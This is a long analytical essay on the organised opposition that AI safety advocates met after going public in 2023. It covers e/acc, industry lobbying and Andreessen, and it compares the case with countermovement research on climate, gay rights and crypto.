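# Opposition to AI Safety Advocacy After It Went Public

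## How AI risk advocacy moved from quiet persuasion to public warnings

AI safety advocates try to persuade companies, governments and voters to guard against catastrophic harm from advanced artificial intelligence. Their gravest claim is that AI systems more capable than people could escape human control and kill everyone, or leave humanity permanently without power over its own future. A small circle of philosophers, programmers and computer scientists took up the problem in the early 2000s, and for about twenty years they talked mostly to each other and to people they hoped to recruit. The public turn began in early 2023, when many of them started addressing the public instead, through open letters, media campaigns and lobbying.

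Opposition to AI safety advocates became organised in the same period. People who wanted AI built faster adopted a common name, companies lobbied against safety bills, and investors put money into elections. Many of these opponents call the advocates "doomers". Advocates disagree about whether they provoked this opposition by going public, which matters because they still have to decide how outspoken to be.

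### The quiet norms

The early norms of AI risk advocacy were unwritten habits. Advocates spoke to researchers, funders and officials, published long technical essays, and avoided the mass media. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* (2026) recounts that the discussion ran in private for years, and that participants saw little point in explaining their field to people who would never draft a policy. There were exceptions, as in 2014, when the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* became a bestseller and Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk both voiced alarm in public. But hardly anyone was asking voters or legislators for a law.

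Holden Karnofsky's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, published in May 2016, gave the fullest early account of the reasons for quiet persuasion. Karnofsky led the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker close to effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to do the most good and whose donors have funded much AI safety work. He feared that publicity would produce exaggerated press coverage, that the coverage would make premature regulation more likely, and that AI researchers who disliked such regulation would become hostile to any talk of risk. He believed publicity had already distorted the coverage to some degree. He also thought regulation at that time would do harm, because the AI systems of 2016 posed few risks and did much good, and a law might drive research underground or abroad.

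This was a forecast of counter-mobilization (organised action to stop a movement from getting what it asks for), made seven years before AI risk advocacy went public. Karnofsky had scientists in mind rather than investors or politicians, and his team's conversations with AI researchers only weakly supported his fear. The team sought out sceptics, asked 35 researchers to talk, and held 25 conversations. They met fewer strong sceptics than they had expected, but a few prominent researchers who were probably sceptics declined to talk, so the sample may have underrepresented them. Most of the researchers they spoke to had given the subject little thought.

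Fear of ridicule came partly from the field's history. *Facing AI extinction* (2023), a New Scientist essay by a researcher with ten years in AI, attributes the profession's silence to culture and history more than to any good argument against the danger. By 2012, AI researchers had lived through several rounds of inflated promises, and talk of human-level machines sounded like another round. Laypeople tended to associate it with the *Terminator* films.

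Advocates also risked losing friends who built AI. In August 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community*, imagined a world where oil executives and climate activists belonged to one happy "fossil fuel community" and went to the same parties. Alexander argued that AI was similar, since two of the biggest safety teams worked inside DeepMind and OpenAI, the two biggest builders of the technology. Katja Grace (2022), in *Let’s think about slowing down AI*, collected the objections she had heard to any attempt at slowing AI down, and agreed with another writer that the topic was under a "quasi-taboo". One objection came from the researcher Steven Byrnes, who expected a push for regulation to fail and to make AI researchers see safety people as "their enemies, morons, weirdos, Luddites" in the process. Others spoke of "defecting" against friends,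 a word Grace rejected. She answered that powerful AI builders might well punish advocates for pressing their case, but that this prediction did not make it wrong to do so.

Byrnes's objection would apply to a demand for regulation whether advocates made it on television or in a senator's office. It concerns what advocates ask for, which is a separate question from how publicly they warn. The norms of quiet persuasion had treated the two as one question.

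Advocates also worried that warnings would start an arms race. It is easier to convince a minister or an investor that AI will be powerful than that its makers may be unable to control it. Someone who accepts only the first claim will conclude that the right side should build it first. Advocates could point to *Superintelligence*, a book about the dangers of AI that, according to Transformer, helped motivate OpenAI's founders to start the company.

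Partisan capture was another risk, because if one political party adopted AI safety, the other might reject it on principle. In the worst case described in *Preventing AI safety politicization*, one party opposes all safety measures, and long-term hope of averting the dangers all but disappears. The damage would also be hard to undo. Stefan Schubert and Ben Garfinkel developed this point in 2017, for effective altruism in general rather than for AI. They defined the reversibility of a move from state A to state B as one divided by the direct cost of getting back to A. A movement can become political or large much more easily than it can return to being neutral or small, just as a white cloth is easier to dye black than to make white again. They argued that a movement often has reason to wait when it is uncertain and expects to learn more.

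The second half of their argument is less favorable to the quiet norms. If a movement has at least a fixed chance *p* of taking the irreversible step each year, the chance that it has not done so after *n* years is at most (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, which shrinks towards zero. With *p* at 5 percent, that limit is about 36 percent after twenty years and 8 percent after fifty. The result holds only if the yearly chance never falls below *p*, so a movement that grew steadily better at restraining itself could escape it. Such improvement is unlikely with silence about AI, since one well-known person with a magazine column can break it for everybody. If so, the quiet norms were always likely to be temporary, and the choice was mostly about when they would end.

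### The public turn

The main events came within about fifteen months.

- 30 November 2022: OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that more than a million people tried in its first week.
- 22 March 2023: The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause for at least six months the training of any system more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model.
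- 30 May 2023: The Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, released a one-sentence statement that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of experts signed, among them the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.
- September 2023: US Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed a framework for licensing developers of advanced AI.
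- February 2024: State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in California, a bill to make developers of the most expensive models take precautions against catastrophe. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September.

The change is easiest to follow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley research group that Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000. Its staff had mostly done technical research and spoken to people who might join the work. In a January 2024 strategy update, MIRI (2024) explained why it was making policy and communications its main work. Its leaders had lost hope that researchers would solve the technical problem in time, ChatGPT and GPT-4 had impressed some of them more than they expected, and people outside the field had listened to their warnings. In March 2023, Yudkowsky had called in *TIME* for an indefinite worldwide ban on large new training runs,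 and his article was the magazine's most-visited page for a week. Later that year Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, opened a forum on AI by asking guests to estimate the probability of doom. By May 2024, MIRI's stated objective was to persuade the major powers to shut down the development of frontier AI, the most capable systems of the day, everywhere (MIRI, 2024).

Lisa Thiergart of the institute dissented in the January update. She expected technical evidence presented to government scientists and laboratory managers to be more effective than philosophical arguments presented to the public.

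Advocates had prepared little for any of this. *Why was the AI Alignment community so unprepared for this moment?* is a complaint from inside the movement that nobody had drawn up tools or plans for persuading a wider audience before the spring of 2023. The public therefore heard separate appeals, from a six-month pause to a permanent halt, and opponents could choose which to answer.

### The opponents

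The people who objected have little in common, and some of them would be appalled to share a list.

Effective accelerationists (e/acc), an online movement named in 2022, want AI developed as fast as possible and regard regulation as an obstacle to progress. Their motive is ideological. Investors often use the same language, but they also have a financial motive because they hold stakes in young companies, which have fewer lawyers than Google to handle new rules. Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who belongs to both camps, has dismissed efforts to communicate AI risks as "propaganda" funded by "unaccountable dark money," Transformer reports.

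AI companies are harder to classify as supporters or opponents. The chief executives of three leading companies signed the extinction statement, and several have asked for regulation in general terms. But they also sell AI, and they tend to oppose a particular bill when it would cost them money, delay a release or expose them to lawsuits, though this varies from firm to firm.

Open-source developers publish their models for anyone to download and modify. They cannot recall the copies, so a law that held them responsible for later misuse could end the practice. Many also distrust any arrangement that would let a few corporations control advanced AI, and suspect that safety rules would do so.

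Critics of present-day harms study biased algorithms, surveillance, working conditions and the concentration of corporate power. Unlike the other groups, most of them want more regulation, but they oppose the extinction warning. Nature's 2023 editorial *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* made their case, arguing that talk of all-powerful machines spurs nations to compete, weakens the argument for regulating the industry, and lets a narrow set of executives and technologists dominate the debate. The first point is the same arms-race worry that had kept the advocates quiet. The dispute began before the advocates went public. *Diary of a Doomer*, a memoir of twelve years of arguing about AI risk, traces it to a belief that attention to one kind of harm must come at the expense of the other, and cites a 2016 article as an early example.

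Tech-right politicians are Republicans and officials with close ties to Silicon Valley, such as Vice President JD Vance and the investor David Sacks, whom President Trump appointed as an AI adviser. They see safety rules as a handicap in the competition with China, and often as a project of the political left. But the left does not necessarily support safety advocates. A former Biden official, quoted in Politico and later in Transformer, thought that Silicon Valley placed effective altruists barely to the right of Senator Elizabeth Warren, while the left in Washington saw them as the devil.

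### Two things called "the AI backlash"

Journalists use the phrase "AI backlash" both for opposition to safety advocates and for public hostility to AI companies, data centres and automation. People in the second group, the anti-AI backlash, want less AI or want its owners to have less power, whereas most opponents of safety advocacy want AI to spread faster.

Of the two, the anti-AI backlash involves many more people. An NBC News poll that Transformer cited in spring 2026 found that American voters had a worse net opinion of AI than of ICE, the immigration enforcement agency. Fear of extinction had little to do with it. In a 2025 survey by the group Seismic, extinction ranked last among the public's concerns about AI in every demographic group.

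Advocates and the angry public reacted very differently to an attack in San Francisco on 10 April 2026. Someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Police arrested a 20-year-old who had reportedly written about extinction from AI and posted in the online forum of PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to AI development. PauseAI condemned the attack without reservation, while many Instagram and Reddit users who showed no interest in superintelligence cheered it.

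The two can still affect each other. Senator Bernie Sanders, a leading voice of the popular anger, met Yudkowsky at MIRI's offices in February 2026, and some organisers want to combine the causes. A commenter in *Likelihood of an anti-AI backlash* warned that if anger over lost jobs becomes identified with one party, the other may start to use "AI safety" as an insult. Still, a poll that shows voters turning against AI doesn't show that they have turned against the people who warn about it.

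### Three rival answers

One explanation for the opposition is that the public letters and talk of extinction frightened and insulted people who would otherwise have ignored AI safety, and gave them a common enemy. On this view, a quieter movement would have faced less resistance even with the same legislative goals. If that is right, we would expect opponents to cite the public warnings as their reason for organising, and modest bills from discreet sponsors to pass without much trouble.

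Another view is that publicity only started the fight sooner. Any rule strict enough to slow a frontier developer costs somebody a lot of money, and whoever stands to lose it will resist once they find out, however politely advocates asked. If so, opposition should be stronger the more a proposal would cost, and quiet work would only have delayed it. Advocates could use that delay to win allies or gather evidence, or they could waste it while the industry grows richer.

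The remaining explanation is that the opposition comes from the money flowing into AI, the timing of elections, rivalry with China, and a general dislike of technology regulation, whether it concerns privacy, copyright, cryptocurrency or extinction. If this is right, we would expect the same people to oppose rules unrelated to catastrophic risk about as strongly.

Different answers can be true of different opponents. Critics focused on AI's present-day harms disagreed with the advocates years before the pause letter, and effective accelerationism also had its name before the letter. A company that stayed silent through 2023 and hired lobbyists when a bill appeared fits the second answer better than the first.

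ChatGPT makes all three hard to test. Its reception helped persuade MIRI to go public, and investors saw from it how much money regulation might cost them. Warnings and opposition would both have grown after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 even if neither had affected the other, so the order of events proves little. Cases where one grew without the other are more useful, such as a bill that drew fierce lobbying but little publicity, or a burst of publicity when there was no bill.

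## What research on other movements says about provoked opposition

Sociologists and political scientists have long asked why some movements meet organised resistance while others meet only indifference. They disagree about the effect of publicity. Some of the cases they study are useful here because they separate factors that appeared together in AI. Climate scientists advised officials for two decades before their subject became front-page news, and the cryptocurrency industry built an enormous election fund even though nobody was warning that Bitcoin would cause human extinction.

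### Success, threat and allies

David Meyer and Suzanne Staggenborg published the best-known theory of countermovements in 1996. As Simin Fadaee's chapter in Derichs and Fennert's *Women’s Movements and Countermovements* (2014) summarises it, countermovements arise when the original movement shows signs of success, its goals threaten some group's interests, and that group can find political allies to help it organise. Meyer and Staggenborg add that opposition is more likely to last if opponents can present the dispute as part of a larger clash of values.

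This list does not include publicity, since people have little reason to spend money fighting a famous movement that has no hope of succeeding. But publicity matters indirectly, because friendly press coverage and a place on the parliamentary agenda are visible signs of success. Mayer Zald and Bert Useem, whom Fadaee also quotes, gave visibility more weight in 1987. They thought that any visible and effective movement imposes burdens on other people, gives them grievances, and shows them by example that organising works.

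So according to the theory, publicity could provoke opposition or merely hasten it. Which it does depends largely on whether the opponents would have noticed the movement anyway. A company with a Washington office reads bills whether or not they are in the news, while a programmer who dislikes regulation on principle may hear of the movement only when its leaders appear in *TIME*.

Abortion is the standard case. Staggenborg's *Movement and Countermovement Mobilization in the US Abortion Conflict* reports that opponents were already organising before the Supreme Court legalised abortion nationwide in *Roe v. Wade* in 1973. Several states had loosened their laws, the first freestanding clinic had opened in New York in 1970, and the Catholic Church offered opponents its existing infrastructure. Losing in *Roe* roused them most, and they immediately asked Congress for a constitutional amendment.

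Staggenborg also describes what followed *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, the 1992 ruling that kept *Roe* but allowed new restrictions. Both sides quickly claimed to have lost, because a threat attracts supporters. Organisations that need donors tend to describe their enemies as powerful and themselves as provoked, which is a reason to be cautious about what any movement's opponents say of their own motives.

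Fadaee counts a group as a countermovement only if it is itself a social movement, with looser membership than an interest group. Effective accelerationism may qualify, but a trade association does not. Much of the resistance to AI safety rules comes from companies that already employ people to fight expensive rules and don't need to be provoked to defend their revenue. The theory was built on volunteers, so it is probably more useful for understanding the online opponents of AI safety than the corporate ones.

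Money also affects how long each side lasts. *Growth and Decline of Opposing Movements* compared 26 gun control groups with 29 gun rights groups in the United States. Both sides grew during policy fights and after events that drew attention to guns, but the side with steadier income kept growing longer. The gun rights groups also depended far less on moments of public attention. If AI is similar, a burst of alarm could strengthen both camps for a few months and leave the better-funded one ahead.

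*Movement-Countermovement Dynamics and Mobilizing the Electorate* (2018) argues from US Senate results that opposing voters mobilise only when rival organisations persuade them that a movement's electoral victory would threaten their interests. On this view, visible protest gives those organisations an opportunity to do so because it signals the movement's chance of winning.

### Bringing in the bystanders

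Other theorists see publicity as a way for the weaker side to improve its position. E. E. Schattschneider gave the classic statement of this view in a 1957 address to American political scientists, *Intensity, Visibility, Direction and Scope*, and developed it in his 1960 book *The Semi-Sovereign People*. If Tom and Dick are fighting and Harry steps in, the fight changes whatever Harry does. The winning side therefore has reason to keep the fight private. Losers who find their position intolerable take the fight to the public authorities, which Schattschneider called the "socialization" of conflict.

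AI risk advocates in 2023 looked much like his losers. They had spent years in a small circle where the companies had the computers, the staff and most of the money, and MIRI's leaders had concluded that technical research would not be finished in time. Appealing to voters and legislators brought new participants into the conflict.

Schattschneider expected newcomers to a conflict to join both sides. He said no conflict can develop "without a tremendous consolidation of forces on both sides". An advocate who goes public should therefore expect organised opponents, and their appearance is not proof that going public was a mistake.

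He thought the greatest danger to a cause was a bigger quarrel that takes away the public's attention and loyalty. Several issues could do this to AI safety, including rivalry with China, lost jobs and the price of electricity, so advocates could lose even without strong opposition.

Schattschneider admitted that this is a way of looking at politics rather than a finding, and he offered no data on how often losers gain by widening a fight.

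### Where business wins quietly

In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), the political scientist Pepper Culpepper studied the rules on hostile takeovers, in which a buyer acquires a company against its managers' wishes. Takeovers lead to layoffs and reorganisations, but the public rarely pays attention to the rules that govern them. Parties and legislatures mostly stay away, and organised managers get to write the rules. Culpepper attributed the managers' influence to their skill at lobbying and the deference of legislators, and explicitly not to campaign donations.

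The book's last chapter, *Business Power and Democratic Politics* (2010), concludes that the more the public cares about an issue, the less business can exercise disproportionate influence over it. Political scientists call this public attention salience.

If the result carries over to AI, the quiet norms had a drawback that their defenders rarely considered. Advocates kept the subject out of the news partly to avoid making enemies, but companies do best on issues that nobody follows. A company that can get its way with a regulator in private doesn't need to run hostile advertisements. The amount of opposition is therefore a poor guide to whether advocates have harmed their own cause. Opposition might have been slight in the quiet years because companies were winning, then grown because they had begun to worry.

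Groups other than companies can also succeed by working out of public view. *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times* (Culpepper, 2021) discusses research on Danish trade unions that did so. A few specialists whom officials trusted might have done the same for AI safety, at least until a group with more lobbyists got involved.

Business has also learned to fight in public. Culpepper describes how Swiss companies lost popular votes on immigration and executive pay, but helped to defeat an inheritance tax by arguing that it would put small and medium-sized firms out of business. Public attention can also divide companies. When large British banks realised after the financial crisis that the government would impose structural reforms, each fought for its own interests instead of their common ones. AI companies differ in size, business model and attitude to open-source software, so a serious bill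 might split them too.

### Climate before and after 1988

In the case of climate change, a long period of quiet persuasion came before a public warning with a clear date. President Lyndon Johnson's science advisers described the warming effect of carbon dioxide in a 1965 report. In 1979 a National Academy of Sciences panel estimated that doubling atmospheric carbon dioxide would warm the planet by about 3°C. Neither report led to binding limits on emissions, and industry formed no coalition to prevent such limits.

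On 23 June 1988, during a heatwave, the NASA scientist James Hansen told a Senate committee that he was 99 percent confident global warming was real. His testimony made front pages. The following year, oil, coal, car and electricity companies and their trade associations formed the Global Climate Coalition, which cast doubt on the science and lobbied against mandatory emissions cuts.

The companies may have been reacting to Hansen's publicity, to the prospect of regulation, or to both, since the two came within months of each other. A conference in Toronto in June 1988 called for a 20 percent cut in carbon dioxide emissions by 2005. Governments created the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change later that year, and talk of a treaty followed. We cannot tell from the dates which mattered more to the companies.

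The coalition's later history is more informative. It fought the 1997 Kyoto Protocol, which set binding targets for rich countries, and disbanded in 2002, the year after President George W. Bush rejected the protocol. By then an American limit on emissions had become less likely, although warnings about the climate had not become any quieter and would soon become much louder. Several large members, including BP, Shell and Ford, had also left, which fits Culpepper's observation that public fights can divide an industry.

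In a 2014 study, the sociologist Robert Brulle used tax records from 2003 to 2010 to examine 91 American think tanks, advocacy groups and trade associations that opposed action on climate change. Their combined income was slightly over $900 million a year, of which he could trace an average of $64 million to foundations, most of them conservative. The larger figure covers everything these organisations did, and many of them also worked on other issues, such as taxes and health care, so it is a mistake to cite it as the annual budget of climate denial, as people often do.

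Think tanks that already opposed regulation in general could easily add climate to the issues they worked on. Their opposition fits the idea that resistance comes from a standing dislike of regulation, and Hansen's testimony at most drew their attention to climate.

Brulle's 2018 study of lobbying supports a different explanation for the companies' opposition, that they were responding to the threat of legislation rather than to publicity. He counted more than $2 billion spent on lobbying Congress about climate between 2000 and 2016, and found that spending rose and fell with the prospects of major legislation. It peaked in 2009, when the House of Representatives passed a bill to cap emissions. Al Gore's film *An Inconvenient Truth* had drawn wide public attention to climate three years earlier, when lobbying was much lower. The totals include some companies that wanted a bill, so they don't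 measure opposition alone, but the gap between the film and the peak is about the best evidence in this history for separating the effect of publicity from that of threatened legislation.

### The backlash that researchers could not find

Gay rights advocates heard for years that the public would turn on them unless they slowed down. Even Ruth Bader Ginsburg, a liberal Supreme Court justice, worried publicly about a backlash. Bishin, Hayes and colleagues looked for such a backlash in *Opinion Backlash and Public Attitudes* (2015, in print 2016). They defined it as a large, lasting shift in opinion against a group or its cause, set off by an event that upsets the existing order.

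*Granting gay rights does not lead to public opinion backlash* (2016) reports an experiment with 2,402 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each person read one randomly assigned news story that the researchers had made up. In one story a court legalised same-sex marriage in Oregon, in another the state legislature did so, and a third described a gay pride parade. The control group read about gun control. Everyone then answered questions about their warmth towards gays and lesbians, their support for same-sex marriage, and how much the issue mattered to them.

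The researchers found no backlash, even when they looked separately at evangelical Christians and at people who strongly favour social hierarchy, the groups they thought most likely to react.

Because a made-up story is a mild provocation, the researchers also studied the response to a real event. On 26 June 2013 the Supreme Court struck down most of the federal Defense of Marriage Act and, in a second case, cleared the way for same-sex marriage in California. In the following days the researchers gave the control version of the survey to a new sample. Opinion on gay marriage, the intensity of people's feelings and their warmth towards gays and lesbians were the same as before the rulings.

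Mechanical Turk workers are not representative of Americans, but the researchers checked larger surveys and concluded that neither their sample nor the late date of the experiment explained the result. Other scholars have found some shifts in opinion. In *Elite Mobilization*, Bishin, Hayes and colleagues (2020) cite work showing that public support for legal gay relationships fell after the Supreme Court's ruling in *Lawrence v. Texas*, and similar work on the Massachusetts decision that legalised gay marriage there. They reply that such changes often seem to fade or to go in different directions in different groups, while support for gay rights kept rising over the longer run.

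Many people did fight gay rights, with some success. Iowa's supreme court legalised same-sex marriage in 2009, and voters removed three of its judges in 2010. Journalists treated the vote as a textbook case of backlash. Bishin and colleagues studied campaign contributions in Iowa and other states, and how many voters left the judges' contest blank on their ballots. They argue that organised opponents led the campaign and mobilised people who already agreed with them. They concede that it is hard to test decisively whether such opposition starts with the public or with organised leaders.

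The political scientist Vesla Weaver describes "frontlash", in which people who have lost one argument regain ground by raising a new issue. For example, an opponent of AI safety who cannot persuade voters that the technology is harmless may talk about China instead.

The gay-rights research gives some reason to doubt that ordinary people who hear about extinction from AI will find the idea absurd or offensive and turn against safety, though polls on AI itself are better evidence. The experiments are not evidence against the separate fear that a small, organised group will notice and fight back. The comparison is also imperfect because a halt to frontier AI would cost a large industry a great deal of revenue, which same-sex marriage did not.

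### Crypto money without a doom movement

Fairshake is a super PAC, a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. Most of its money came from the cryptocurrency companies Coinbase and Ripple and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Fairshake and its two affiliated committees, one backing Republicans and the other Democrats, raised more than $200 million for the 2024 elections and spent about $130 million, which made the group one of the largest spenders in congressional races that year.

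Fairshake, the crypto industry's network of super PACs, seldom mentioned crypto in its advertisements. In California it spent about $10 million against Katie Porter, a Democrat running for the Senate, on advertisements that attacked her honesty, and she lost the primary in March 2024. In Ohio it spent about $40 million to help the Republican Bernie Moreno defeat Sherrod Brown, who chaired the Senate Banking Committee and distrusted the industry. It also spent about $10 million each on the Democrats Elissa Slotkin in Michigan and Ruben Gallego in Arizona, who both won. Legislators in either party could see that the network might spend heavily against them if they opposed crypto and might help them if they supported it.

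Fairshake, the crypto industry's super PAC, fits poorly with Culpepper's theory that business does best when it avoids attention and that donations matter little. The industry ran a great many television ads, but they were about other subjects, so most voters still had no reason to think about crypto when they chose a senator.

Most of the candidates Fairshake favoured won, although many were running in safe seats. In July 2025 Congress passed a law the crypto industry had wanted on stablecoins, which are digital tokens pegged to currencies such as the dollar. Members of both parties voted for it. It is hard to say how much Fairshake's spending contributed, since President Trump had also embraced crypto.

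Rich technology investors had already paid for an election campaign of $100 million or more over how securities law treats crypto, although no movement had accused crypto of endangering humanity. So if AI investors spend that much on elections, the sum alone is not evidence that talk of extinction provoked them. Andreessen Horowitz funded the crypto campaign and later an AI super PAC, and it is hard to believe that it funded the second only because of warnings about extinction.

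The comparison with crypto does not entirely rule out provocation. Crypto faced no extinction warning, but it had loud critics and bad publicity, especially after the exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022. It also faced a direct regulatory threat, as the Securities and Exchange Commission had sued both Coinbase and Ripple, and that threat alone could explain the spending. Crypto is also only one industry, and it shares a major donor with AI, so the two campaigns are hardly independent.

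AI companies also resist people who never mention extinction. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) analysed 43 disputes in which workers, patients, students, campaigners or regulators made specific demands of those who build or use AI. The institutions they challenged denied responsibility, played down the harm, defended the algorithm, avoided scrutiny, or made small concessions to gain time. Even a modest request, such as compensation for one person, could start a dispute. The study left out manifestos and general criticism that made no concrete demand, so its cases cannot show whether a warning alone would have drawn the same responses.

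### What each explanation predicts

The table sets out what each of the three explanations of the opposition to AI safety advocacy predicts, taken in its pure form.

| Explanation | Timing | Targets | Who opposes what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publicity provoked the opposition | Opponents organise after famous warnings, even when no bill is pending | Outspoken advocates and their language; discreet sponsors of similar rules have an easier time | People with little money at stake join in, and object to the movement itself |
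| Publicity brought it forward | Opponents organise when a costly rule has a chance of passing, including one that few voters have heard of | The expensive provisions, whoever proposes them | Companies that would bear the cost fight the particular bill, and relent if it becomes cheap |
| It had other causes | Activity follows investment, elections and rivalry with China, with similar campaigns in industries that face no extinction warnings | Technology regulation of every kind, including privacy and copyright | The same donors and politicians oppose rules unrelated to catastrophic risk |

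## What effective accelerationists and Marc Andreessen argued

The first people to organise against AI safety advocates did so before the advocates went public. In May 2022, six months before ChatGPT's release, a Twitter account called Beff Jezos announced effective accelerationism (e/acc). Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked at Google, ran the account, though few people knew this until the end of 2023. His announcement, quoted in Nadia Asparouhova's *Tech Strikes Back* (The New Atlantis, Winter 2024), introduced e/acc as a product of the "tech Twitter schizosphere". He later admitted that the post was partly a joke. Timnit Gebru, an AI researcher who often criticises the industry, called the group "absolutely bonkers".

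Verdon had met the other founders during the pandemic in live audio conversations on Twitter Spaces. Many of them worked for big technology companies, found the work too cautious, and used pseudonyms so their employers wouldn't punish them for complaining about it. They wanted an ideology that treated engineers as heroes.

### An argument from physics

The fullest early statement of their views is *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, a set of bullet points that appeared on the Beff Jezos newsletter in July 2022. Stripped of jargon, the argument goes like this:

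1. Life began because matter rearranges itself to draw energy from its surroundings. The physicist Jeremy England calls this process dissipative adaptation.
2. The universe therefore favours futures in which matter captures more free energy (energy that can do work) and turns it into entropy, or disorder. Evolution is a special case, since living things that copy themselves use up energy faster. Intelligence is another, because it helps them find resources.
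3. Companies, states and whole civilisations are larger organisms of the same kind. Markets steer resources to the ones that prove useful, so capitalism is itself a form of intelligence.
4. Markets adapt best when their participants try many different things. Regulators reduce that variety, and they can't predict what their rules will do in such a complex system.
5. People should therefore speed the process up, and let the market discover what each new technology is good for.

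The founders contrasted this programme with the "anti-AGI factions of EA". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.

The physics is weaker than it sounds. The Notes credit dissipative adaptation to a "Jarzynski-Crooks fluctuation dissipation theorem", which conflates three separate results. Gavin Crooks proved the relevant one in the late 1990s. It compares the probability of a process with the probability of the same process running backwards. Roughly, P(forward) / P(backward) = *e*<sup>Δ*S*/*k*</sup>, where Δ*S* is the entropy that the forward process produces and *k* is a constant of nature. Smashing an egg produces a lot of entropy, so an egg is vastly more likely to smash than to reassemble itself, but it doesn't follow that eggs tend to smash.

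England used this kind of reasoning to show that anything that copies itself must give off a minimum amount of heat. He also proposed that matter with a steady supply of energy will often get better at absorbing it, and some computer simulations support this. But his hypothesis is about particular systems, and it doesn't establish a law of physics that favours larger civilisations. Intelligence and markets also aren't needed to turn free energy into entropy very quickly, since a forest fire does that.

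The fourth step rests on better mathematics. The founders cite Ronald Fisher's theorem of natural selection, and a simple version of it applies to firms. Suppose each firm grows at its own constant rate *w*, and let *m* be the average growth rate, weighted by the firms' size. The average then rises at a rate equal to the variance in growth rates, d*m*/d*t* = Var(*w*). If half of a market grows by 10 percent a year and half by 2 percent, the average starts at 6 percent and at first rises by about 0.16 percentage points a year, as the faster firms gain market share. If every firm grows by 6 percent, the average stays at 6 percent, so a regulator who made all firms behave alike would stop the improvement.

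Selection among firms increases growth, though, and a firm can grow by selling something that harms people. Selection also requires a large population, so that bad firms can go bankrupt while others carry on. Humanity has only one civilisation, so someone who worries about extinction can accept Fisher's result as applied to firms and still object to a trial that can't be repeated if it fails. Verdon conceded in 2023 that more variance brings more potential for harm as well as gain, but he thought the gain was worth it.

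### From what is to what ought to be

Even if the founders' physics were right, it would not by itself show that anyone should follow the "will of the universe", as they say they want to do. The philosopher David Hume made the general point in the eighteenth century that no set of facts about what happens can establish, by itself, what anyone should do. A reader who commented under the Notes asked the founders to imagine a doctor who declines to treat your mother's cancer because the universe wills her death, and who describes at length how the nitrogen in her body will feed younger living things. Everything the doctor says may be true, but nobody would accept it as a reason to let her die.

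The founders could draw two replies from their own writing. One is that they value life and intelligence, which they call a "very special state of matter" and want to preserve and spread, and that physics only tells them how to do so. This avoids Hume's objection, but physics then gives no reason to share the value. It also doesn't settle whether to build powerful machines quickly, because someone who values conscious life may well think it will last longer if people build them slowly.

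The other reply is that resistance is pointless because more intelligent things will win in the end, so people may as well help. *Effective Accelerationism Is Just Technological Authoritarianism With A Smile* (2025), an essay from the website Techdirt, attacks this argument for presenting a technological programme as inevitable and then subordinating human dignity to it. Inevitability is also an odd basis for a movement, because acceleration that will happen anyway doesn't need recruits. If people can slow it down, it isn't inevitable, and someone has to argue that slowing it down would be bad. The founders also don't treat safety agencies as the will of the universe, even though civilisation produced them by the same long process of adaptation that produced stock markets.

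Their view of human beings caused the most alarm. The Notes profess "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", meaning that intelligence needn't live in bodies like ours, and Verdon belonged to a part of the movement that called itself post-humanist. The founders considered the danger that "zombie" machines, intelligent but with no inner experience, might replace conscious beings. They dismissed it by claiming, without offering evidence, that such machines would be at an evolutionary disadvantage. If unconscious machines can outcompete conscious ones, acceleration could lead to a universe without conscious beings, which would be a disaster by the founders' own standards.

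Many people who put "e/acc" in their profiles probably just liked technology and had not thought about any of this. The founders said more than once that they supported work on making AI serve human welfare. According to The New Atlantis, the co-founder who posts as Bayeslord called reliability engineering valuable and added that "the apocalyptoids and the power hungry" should lose.

### Opponents before there was a public campaign

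In early March 2023, Verdon and Bayeslord explained the movement's origins to Marc Andreessen, co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz, and Amjad Masad, who runs the software company Replit. diyhpl.us has a rough transcript, titled *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca*. The speakers treat the leak of Meta's LLaMA model as that day's news, so the conversation took place about three weeks before the pause letter.

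Verdon said the group "started ripping on EAs and AI safety" in its first conversations and "bonded over that." Effective altruism was popular, and the group decided to "troll" its supporters a bit. A friend known as Zesty came up with the name. At first, five or ten people, perhaps twenty, listened at three or four in the morning. Bayeslord thought the label spread because many people already held the beliefs but had no word for them. It also helped that the group hadn't spelled out its views in 50,000-word rebuttals, which would have given critics more to attack.

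The July 2022 Notes included a list of counter-arguments to "AGI alarmists", so effective accelerationists were hostile to AI safety advocates from the start. Later recollections are weaker evidence of this, because people tend to tidy up their memories of how a movement began, and by March 2023 it had become easy to claim a long-standing dislike of effective altruists. Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency billionaire who had been one of effective altruism's biggest donors, was by then facing fraud charges.

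The pause letter and the extinction statement therefore cannot have created e/acc. This is among the clearest evidence against the view that public warnings provoked the opposition, at least for its first organised group. It is weaker evidence against other kinds of provocation, because the advocates were famous in Silicon Valley even though they had little presence on television. Verdon complained that talented friends had read too much of LessWrong, the online forum where much of the discussion of AI risk took place, and had become depressed about the future. He said he had heard of suicides. Bayeslord summarised Nick Bostrom's 2019 paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* as a recommendation for world government and total surveillance. Bostrom argued only that civilisation might need such measures to survive if some future invention made mass destruction easy. Around January 2022, Bayeslord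 had watched Bankman-Fried gain political influence and begun to fear that someone might put such ideas into practice.

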